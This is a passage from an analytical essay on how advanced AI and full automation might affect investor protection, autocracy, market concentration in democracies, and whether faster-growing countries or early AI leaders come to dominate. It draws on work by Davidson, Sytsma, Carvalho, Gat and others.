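return needed = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − p) − 1

If the safe return is 5 percent and the chance of seizure is 2 percent, investors need a return of 7.1 percent. If the chance of seizure rises to 10 percent, they need 16.7 percent, and projects that would earn less don't get built.

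China has given investors some reason to worry. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling about $37 billion of shares, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. In 2021 the government ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profits, which destroyed most of their value. Foreign direct investment in China fell by more than four-fifths between 2021 and 2023, on the balance-of-payments measure. Lockdowns, a property slump, higher American interest rates and tension with the United States also contributed, so we cannot say how much of the fall came from fear of the government.

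Full automation would make investment far more profitable, which could compensate investors for a higher risk of seizure. In the earlier example of a free and a closed country, each unit of capital produced 0.33 units of output a year and 5 percent of the capital wore out, leaving a return of 28 percent. If the free country took 65 percent of that return to support people without jobs, its investors would keep 9.8 percent. An autocrat who charged no tax could offer the same return on average, even with a 14 percent chance of seizing everything each year. Cautious investors would want a lower risk, but a low-tax autocracy would not have to be very trustworthy to attract capital.

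The ruler could also avoid having to convince investors of his promises by reinvesting the profits from machines he already owned. He would need outside investors most at the beginning, while he had few machines. Governments have often offered foreign mining companies good terms until the mine was working and then demanded more, because the company could not take the mine away. Investors who expected a ruler to do the same with their AI would stay out from the start.

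Investors would have some protection while the ruler still depended on foreign companies for new chips. They could also keep their AI models on computers abroad, so that they could switch off a factory if he seized it. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make it easier to commit credibly to contracts, for instance through systems that carry out an agreement automatically. But a ruler who controls the computers can change the system, so investors can rely on his promise only to the extent that someone else can stop him from breaking it.

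A ruler who no longer needs people may still protect investors for as long as he needs their money or equipment. Once his own machines could build more machines, investment might stay high even without protection for private property. But the country would no longer have independent investors making competing bets, so its growth would depend on how well he and his AI advisers chose investments.

### More like Dubai than Denmark?

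Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, discussed a more comfortable version of this future on Forethought's podcast *ForeCast* in February 2026. The interview notes include the question of why states with very advanced AI might look "more like Dubai than Denmark". Such a state would have rich citizens, good services and open markets, but no elections that could remove the ruler.

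Dubai protects foreign investors partly by borrowing institutions from abroad. Its financial centre has had its own English-language courts since the 2000s, with judges from Britain and other common-law countries. The ruler can change these arrangements at will. In September 2021 he issued a decree that abolished a well-known arbitration centre in the district and moved its work to another body, surprising lawyers who used it. Investors stayed, probably because he had only reorganised the system and had a long record of treating business well.

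Singapore went further in separating commercial from political freedom. For decades after independence, its final court of appeal was the Privy Council in London, which reassured foreign companies. In 1988 the Privy Council ruled that Singapore's courts had wrongly struck an opposition leader, J. B. Jeyaretnam, off the list of lawyers. The government then restricted appeals to London and ended them in 1994. Foreign investment kept growing, so investors evidently trusted the government to respect their contracts even after it removed an outside check on how it treated its opponents.

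The rulers of Singapore and Dubai have both needed people, so neither place shows what a ruler does when he needs nobody. Singapore had no oil and relied on attracting foreign companies and training people to work for them. Dubai still relies on foreign workers, although the World Economic Forum (2019) described the United Arab Emirates' enthusiasm for AI that saves labour. Bankers and engineers can leave Dubai if the government treats them badly, and on the whole it treats them well. Construction workers have fewer choices and fewer protections. If machines replaced both groups, the government would lose its main reason to please foreign residents.

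A listener raised a different objection in a comment on Forethought's page for the interview, citing the Emirates' reported support for a militia accused of mass killings in Sudan. The Emirati government denies supporting it. Even so, a ruler can run an excellent business district and still use his wealth violently where no voter or court can stop him.

Kaire (2026) found in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* that about half of all autocracies became more repressive after opening their economies. Economists such as Milton Friedman had hoped that free markets would eventually loosen dictatorships, because people who did not depend on the state for a job could oppose it without losing their livelihood. But market reforms also create new businesspeople who might push aside the party officials and officers around the leader. To keep these insiders loyal, the leader cracks down on outsiders.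 While carrying out reforms that party bosses disliked, for example, Mexico's presidents repressed opposition groups they had long tolerated.

Governments often reform their economies during a crisis, when protests and repression might have increased anyway, so some of this link may be a coincidence. But the record still shows that markets don't reliably lead to political freedom. South Korea and Taiwan became democratic after their booms, but their governments faced students, strikers and a large middle class whose work the economy needed.

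In Kaire's theory, leaders crack down to reassure insiders only when those insiders are strong. A ruler with AI soldiers would not need to reassure them and so would have one less reason for repression, though AI would also make repression easier. Kaire sees early signs of a related change in China, where Xi Jinping has put a close ally in charge of science and technology policy. The government promotes AI companies that follow Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. The owners of the favoured companies could become a new group of supporters who owe their success to Xi, making him less dependent on the old party elite. These owners would then have good reason to ask him to keep competitors out.

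### A few firms could close off entry in a democracy

Democracies could also lose open markets without a coup. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how this might happen in the United States. He considers it a small but serious risk rather than a forecast:

1. The government wants to stay ahead of China, so it exempts leading AI companies from rules on land, energy and data.
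2. It helps to finance them, protects their models from spies and limits competition so that it can direct the research.
3. Government backing lets these companies borrow cheaply, and they buy up chip makers, power stations and the firms that sell AI services.
4. Other businesses come to rely on them and have to pay whatever they charge.
5. The companies use their wealth to influence politics, and can threaten to cut off anyone who opposes them.

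The fourth step resembles the problem between the king and his lenders. Suppose a firm pays its staff 40 a year and an AI company offers to do the same work for 15. The firm dismisses the staff. If hiring and training new people would now cost 50 a year, the AI company can raise its price to nearly 50, leaving the firm worse off than before. A firm that foresees this may refuse to use AI, which slows growth. A second supplier that charges 18 solves most of the problem, as long as the firm can switch easily.

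Carvalho gives two further reasons why growth might fail. Rich families could use robots to make what they want instead of selling goods to others. A family that owned a car factory might convert it to make household robots, and might grow its own food. There would then be less trade, less measured output and little for the state to tax. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Carvalho expects people to stop learning skills in which AI is overtaking them, which would give companies more reason to replace workers.

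The argument about skills works only if AI is good enough to discourage students from studying but not to replace them. If AI can do all their work, the country loses little output when they stop studying, although they lose their bargaining power. The argument about rich families also exaggerates the damage, because a family that makes everything for itself may consume as much as before while official output falls. Carvalho's scenario is therefore more convincing about how most people could become poor and powerless than about how production could collapse.

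Goldstein and Salib doubt that early leaders could hold on to such power. They point out that John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil and Andrew Carnegie's steel business once had enormous leads, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes, and a democratic government can break up a monopoly, as the United States did with Standard Oil in 1911. But Standard Oil did not supply the government's analysts, police and weapons, and a company whose systems ran the department suing it would be much harder to break up.

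Carvalho accepts that the danger would be smaller if advanced AI were cheap to build and run. In late 2026 most businesses could still change suppliers, because several companies sold similar models and Chinese companies gave theirs away. Government restrictions on freely available models would weaken this protection, even if there were good security reasons for them.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, thinks voters could also lose power while elections continued. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described how this might happen in the United States. Parties would use AI systems from large technology companies to choose their candidates, who would tend to be friendly to those companies. Voters without jobs would support whoever promised the largest payments. A few company owners would decide foreign policy and what the country invested in. Voters could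 still demand money, but they would have little say over who was allowed to compete with the owners' companies.

### The narrow corridor

Governments can also become too weak to protect property. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argued that people are free only where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state. They called a state that society can't restrain a "despotic Leviathan", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state. Under an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to enforce the law, people depend on clans, gangs or private armies for protection.

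*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AI able to match human experts could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. It could give the state far better surveillance and replace the officials who now use judgement in applying the rules. Hammond has argued that perfect enforcement of today's laws would amount to totalitarianism, because legislators wrote many of them expecting officials to catch only some offenders. A government that could find a violation in any company's records could punish whichever companies it liked without changing the law.

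But AI could also help private groups overwhelm the state. Hammond compares the danger to an attack that shuts down a website by flooding it with requests. Suppose a court can decide 10,000 cases a year, and cheap AI lawyers raise the number filed each year from 10,000 to 15,000. After six years the backlog is 30,000 cases, so a new plaintiff waits three years. An investor's property rights are worth much less if a court takes three years to enforce them. Large companies could turn to private judges and guards, while small firms would have to accept whatever their stronger competitors did to them.

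AI judges could help the court, but whoever controlled them could decide every dispute in the country. Bullock and colleagues therefore want people to keep real oversight of automated agencies, and want governments to use technology that protects privacy. Hadshar wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have AI as good as the president's. Without it, a judge who suspected a regulator of blocking a company for political reasons might be unable to check the thousands of automated decisions behind the case.

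## Does faster growth still decide which kind of order spreads?

Growth can help a country's institutions spread by making the country powerful, attractive and worth copying, but it often doesn't. Few African governments have modelled themselves on fast-growing Botswana, and North Korea's system has survived decades of poverty. AI would weaken several of the ways growth has helped liberal institutions spread. It could also make an early lead in AI matter more than the quality of a country's institutions.

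### How open orders have spread

Open orders have sometimes spread through war, as when the United States remade the governments of Japan and West Germany after 1945. Other countries have copied open orders because they seemed to work. Open countries have also attracted migrants and investment, which made them larger and their rivals smaller. Countries with large markets can also set the terms of trade with them. China, for example, made major changes to its domestic rules to join the World Trade Organization in 2001.

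Faster growth in income per person helps with all of this, but slowly. A country's power depends largely on its total output, which is output per person multiplied by population. If democracy makes a country 20 percent richer per person after 25 years, that adds only as much to total output as having 20 percent more people would.

Some writers therefore think power explains the spread of democracy better than growth does. A Carnegie Endowment (2008) commentary argued that democracy spread as the balance of power shifted towards countries that favoured it, and that the shift might not last. In *The Weight of Geopolitics*, Kagan (2016) also asks whether liberal ideas won through power as much as through persuasion.

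### Better institutions or a bigger country?

In *The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers*, the historian Azar Gat (2007) made the most detailed case that power decides which order spreads. He argued that Germany and Japan lost the Second World War because they were too small. Japan's economy had grown faster than any other since 1913. Germany was among the world's leaders in science and industry, and from 1942 it caught up with and then passed the democracies in the share of output it devoted to the war. It still produced far less than the United States. Throughout the twentieth century, America was stronger than the next two powers combined, so its side had a large advantage in any war.

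Gat thinks liberal institutions contributed to America's size by attracting immigrants. But Canada, Australia and New Zealand had similar institutions and stayed much smaller, so America also needed its vast, habitable territory. By contrast, he thinks the Soviet Union's economic system did cause its defeat.

Estimates of democracy's effect on growth are consistent with this argument. If democracy had made America 20 percent richer, an undemocratic America's economy would have been only a sixth smaller, and still far larger than Germany's. But liberal institutions as a whole may have contributed much more than democracy alone, including by attracting many of the immigrants.

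Gat also doubts that events after 1945 show which system works best. Small capitalist countries had no successful authoritarian power to copy or turn to for help, so they may have become democratic partly because of American influence. Most estimates of democracy's effect on growth rely on data from this period, when new democracies may have grown faster partly because the world's richest country wanted them to succeed.

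The political scientists Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry replied in 2009 that dictatorship had helped Germany and Japan lose the Second World War. Nobody could stop Hitler from attacking the Soviet Union or declaring war on the United States, and he put off full mobilisation because he feared discontent at home. Japan's army and navy ran separate, incompatible production systems, while Britain and America coordinated much better. Deudney and Ikenberry expected corruption, inequality and bad information to keep weakening modern autocracies, and thought China's dependence on foreign trade would draw it further into the liberal order. In *Liberal World* (2018), they accepted that hopes of a quick transition to democracy in China and Russia had failed, but still expected the liberal order to survive the relative decline of American power.

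Both explanations of the Allied victory could be right. America's size meant the Allies could make mistakes and still win, and Hitler's own mistakes left him fighting more enemies than he could defeat. Neither explanation requires the democracies to have grown faster.

### Do democracies win wars because they are democracies?

The political scientist David Lake found in 1992 that democracies usually win their wars. Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, repeated Lake's method with newer data and counted 23 democratic victories in 28 wars since 1815, excluding draws. Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, also found that democracies won about 80 percent of their wars.

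Desch doubts that democracies won these wars because they were democratic. In some, the democracy was more than twice as strong as its enemy, and in others an undemocratic ally supplied most of the strength. Lake counts the Second World War as a single democratic victory. But in 1940 Germany defeated France and its allies when the two sides had roughly equal resources, and the Soviet Union later did most of the fighting against Germany. If we instead count a defeat in France and a victory in the Pacific, and leave out the later war in Europe, the democracies' share of victories falls only from 82 to 79 percent, so Desch's argument depends on finding many such cases.

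Dan Reiter thinks democracies win mainly because they choose their wars carefully. In *Exchange on Democracy and Victory* (Ball, Reiter and colleagues, 2011), he explains that an elected leader who starts a war and loses it will probably lose office, while a dictator can often stay in power through repression. Open debate and officers promoted on merit also give elected leaders better advice about their chances. Alexander Downes disputes this in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009), and the 2011 exchange did not settle the dispute. His counterexample is Vietnam, where an American president escalated the war while believing victory was unlikely.

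If Reiter is right, a high share of victories is weak evidence of a country's strength. Suppose a democracy and an equally strong dictatorship each have five opportunities to start a war, with a 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent chance of winning. The democracy fights only the first two and wins 80 percent of its wars on average, which gives it 1.6 expected victories. The dictatorship fights the first four and wins only 60 percent, but it can expect 2.4 victories, so it might conquer more territory, though it would also lose more often.

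Biddle and Long (2004), in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, studied battles instead of wars. They used 223 observations from the twentieth century and measured how many attackers died for each defender killed. More democratic attackers seemed to do better, but after they controlled for schooling, recent coups and culture, more democratic attackers did worse. They measured culture by each country's main religion, which is very crude, and without that measure democracy had no clear effect. Democracy may also help armies indirectly by improving schooling and making coups rarer.

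### What automation does to each route

Automated armies could remove some of the handicaps dictatorships have in war, such as poorly schooled soldiers and officers chosen for their loyalty. Automation could also make elected leaders less cautious. Public support for a war tends to fall as casualties rise, so a leader who could send machines would risk less by starting a doubtful one.

Military strength would then depend less on population and more on how many machines a government could buy. A country with an output of 30 that spends 10 percent on its armed forces can match a country with an output of 100 that spends 3 percent. The Soviet Union kept up with America militarily for decades this way, despite having a smaller economy. A closed country could therefore grow more slowly for a long time without becoming easy to defeat.

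Migrants would add less to a country's power if machines did the work. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and skilled, and the government built the Berlin Wall to stop others from leaving. A state that didn't need their work could have let them go. Free countries would also gain less from receiving migrants. If a government paid every resident an income from taxes on AI, each new arrival would add to the cost, and voters might restrict immigration, much as Gulf citizens have guarded their share of the oil money. Until then, migration could matter more than usual, because fairly few researchers and engineers build the leading AI systems.

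Capital would still move between countries, and they would compete harder for it because it would produce most of their output. But low taxes could draw it to autocracies as well as to free countries.

Governments would probably keep copying whatever seemed successful, but they might conclude that growth doesn't require freedom. When a country grew rich by educating its people and letting them start firms, a ruler who wanted the same growth had some reason to copy its freedoms. If growth came mainly from chips and power stations, he could try to buy those without copying the freedoms. A rich authoritarian China would also give other rulers the kind of model Gat thinks they lacked after 1945.

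China needed foreign customers for its factories, which gave Western governments influence over its laws. A large country whose machines could make most things at home would need foreign customers less, so other governments would have less influence over it. Small countries would still need chips and AI services from abroad, so the suppliers would gain influence over those countries' rules, whether or not the suppliers' own governments were liberal.

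### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Countries have usually kept roughly the same relative size when they grew at the same percentage rate. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that this could change once AI and robots can do all human work. Output could then pay for more machine workers, who would produce more output, and growth could keep accelerating. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect a large acceleration. His simplest model is:

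output after t years = Y ÷ (1 − k × Y × t)

Here Y is the country's starting output, and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the growth rate is k multiplied by current output, so a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. If two economies start at 60 and 40, and k is 0.001 for both, they develop as follows:

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share of the total |
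|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Output in the formula becomes infinite soon afterwards, so the formula can describe only a limited period. But it shows how a country could pull ahead without better institutions, since k is the same for both. If the smaller country's institutions raised its k by 20 percent, it would still fall further behind. It would need a k 50 percent higher to keep the gap from widening (40 × 1.5 = 60).

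Trade makes this harder for a single country, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. America produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson thinks a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. America and its allies already have that much. America might reach it alone if AI had an effect like that of the Industrial Revolution, which raised Britain's share of world output eightfold. If America's output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would go from 25 percent to around 70.

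The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as DeepSeek did with American methods for training AI to reason. They can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use. The leader's companies would also spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn large sums by showing German manufacturers, for example, how to build robots. If several AI companies competed for this business, the manufacturers might keep most of the gains.

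But as growth speeds up, copying has to become faster to keep the gap from widening. If a follower is always two years behind, a leader that grows by 3 percent a year is only about 6 percent richer, while a leader whose output doubles every year is four times as rich.

To stop the copying, the leader's government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Davidson thinks a democracy would struggle to do this, because companies would resist and many citizens would object to making the whole world poorer. He considers such a ban more likely if a small group seized power in the leading country, or if America and its allies extended their chip export restrictions in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. In the first case, the country would have lost its liberal institutions before it outgrew the world.

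Davidson's second argument is that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking unclaimed resources, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have an overwhelming advantage. If countries claimed space in proportion to their output, one that had reached 90 percent of world output could claim 90 percent of the new resources, and its rivals could not catch up later by copying its technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with only 60 percent of output could take nearly everything. He describes all these conclusions as tentative.

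### When does a temporary lead last?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the RAND Corporation, examines when an early lead in AI would fade and when it would grow. The model has a leading bloc and a following one, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In its simplest version, hardware is plentiful and the lead grows if:

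b × r > a × c

Here a is the rate at which the follower's copying alone would shrink a lead in quality, and c is the same rate for a lead in use. The number b measures how much wider use improves the leader's AI, for instance by producing data, and r measures how much better AI leads to wider use. Suppose a and c are both 0.2, so that copying alone would shrink each lead by about 20 percent a year. If b and r are both 0.1, both leads disappear over time. If b and r are both 0.3, both leads eventually grow by about 10 percent a year, even though the follower never stops copying.

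A hardware shortage can slow the leading bloc, but it can also protect its lead, because a richer bloc can buy more chips and power stations, use more AI, learn from that use and become richer still.

Sytsma simulated 20 years of competition between a leader and a follower under thousands of combinations of assumptions. The lead tended to fade in about a fifth of the runs. In 39 to 62 percent of all runs, depending on how long the initial head start lasted and how quickly investment adjusted, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. That requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster, which is probably many times what democracy has added to annual growth.

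These shares are not probabilities, because the model's assumptions made large gaps common. In 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, better AI directly sped up the invention of still better AI. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect at random from a range in which five-eighths of the values made a lead in AI quality reinforce itself. The model also assumes that AI can replace all human labour and that people keep control of it.

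Sytsma tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by strongly restricting the leader's chips and supply chains, starting when the leader was already five times as rich. This worked in only 12 percent of runs where AI quality was reinforcing itself. It worked in 93 percent of runs where AI quality was not, although there were only about 80 of these. Acting earlier helped more than imposing stronger restrictions.

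### The leader may not have the better institutions

In both Davidson's and Sytsma's models, growth could matter more than ever, but which country grew faster would depend heavily on who was ahead when growth sped up. A closed country that was already ahead might outgrow a freer country that used its resources better. A free country might also win because of an earlier lead, even after its institutions had stopped giving it any advantage.

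Liberal institutions may still deserve some credit for such a lead. America's universities, open markets and immigrants helped it build the leading AI companies, though its size and wealth helped too. If those institutions produced the lead, they could decide the outcome even if they stopped helping afterwards. But American models were only months ahead of the best Chinese ones in late 2026, so a theft or a few bad decisions about where to build data centres could also decide who is ahead at the critical time.

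A country can also keep its lead after losing its liberal institutions. If its president used AI to take power permanently, its economy might still grow faster than the rest of the world's, and other governments would then be dealing with a dictatorship. Keeping AI technology from rivals could require more secrecy and more government control over companies, which would make such a takeover easier.

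### When slower growth doesn't mean defeat

Sytsma leaves open whether an enormous economic lead would bring political or military control. Nuclear weapons are the main reason it might not. North Korea has a tiny economy, but a country that invaded it would risk losing a city to a nuclear strike. A much richer country could still surround a nuclear-armed state, refuse to trade with it and take most of the new resources. It might also learn to find submarines or shoot down missiles well enough that nuclear weapons no longer protected slower-growing countries.

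Davidson's analysis leaves out military intervention. A country that expected to fall a hundredfold behind would have a reason to attack or sabotage the leader's data centres while it still could. The leader might share some of its gains to prevent this, and the slower countries would then keep their independence without catching up.

Alliances have protected slower-growing countries before. In the 1950s and 1960s South Korea was probably no richer than the North, but American troops helped protect it until it grew rich. A free country that lost its growth advantage could survive in the same way if a stronger ally had reason to defend it. Autocracies can have powerful allies too. China, for example, has supported North Korea since the 1950s.

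Control of the chip supply can also protect a country or bloc that is growing more slowly. Democracies and their partners control most of this supply chain, and rivals would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before they could make the most advanced chips without its machines. But China refines most of the world's rare-earth metals, which many advanced machines need, and it restricted their export in 2025. Each side can therefore slow its rival until the rival learns to make what it now buys. AI that was good at engineering could shorten that time.
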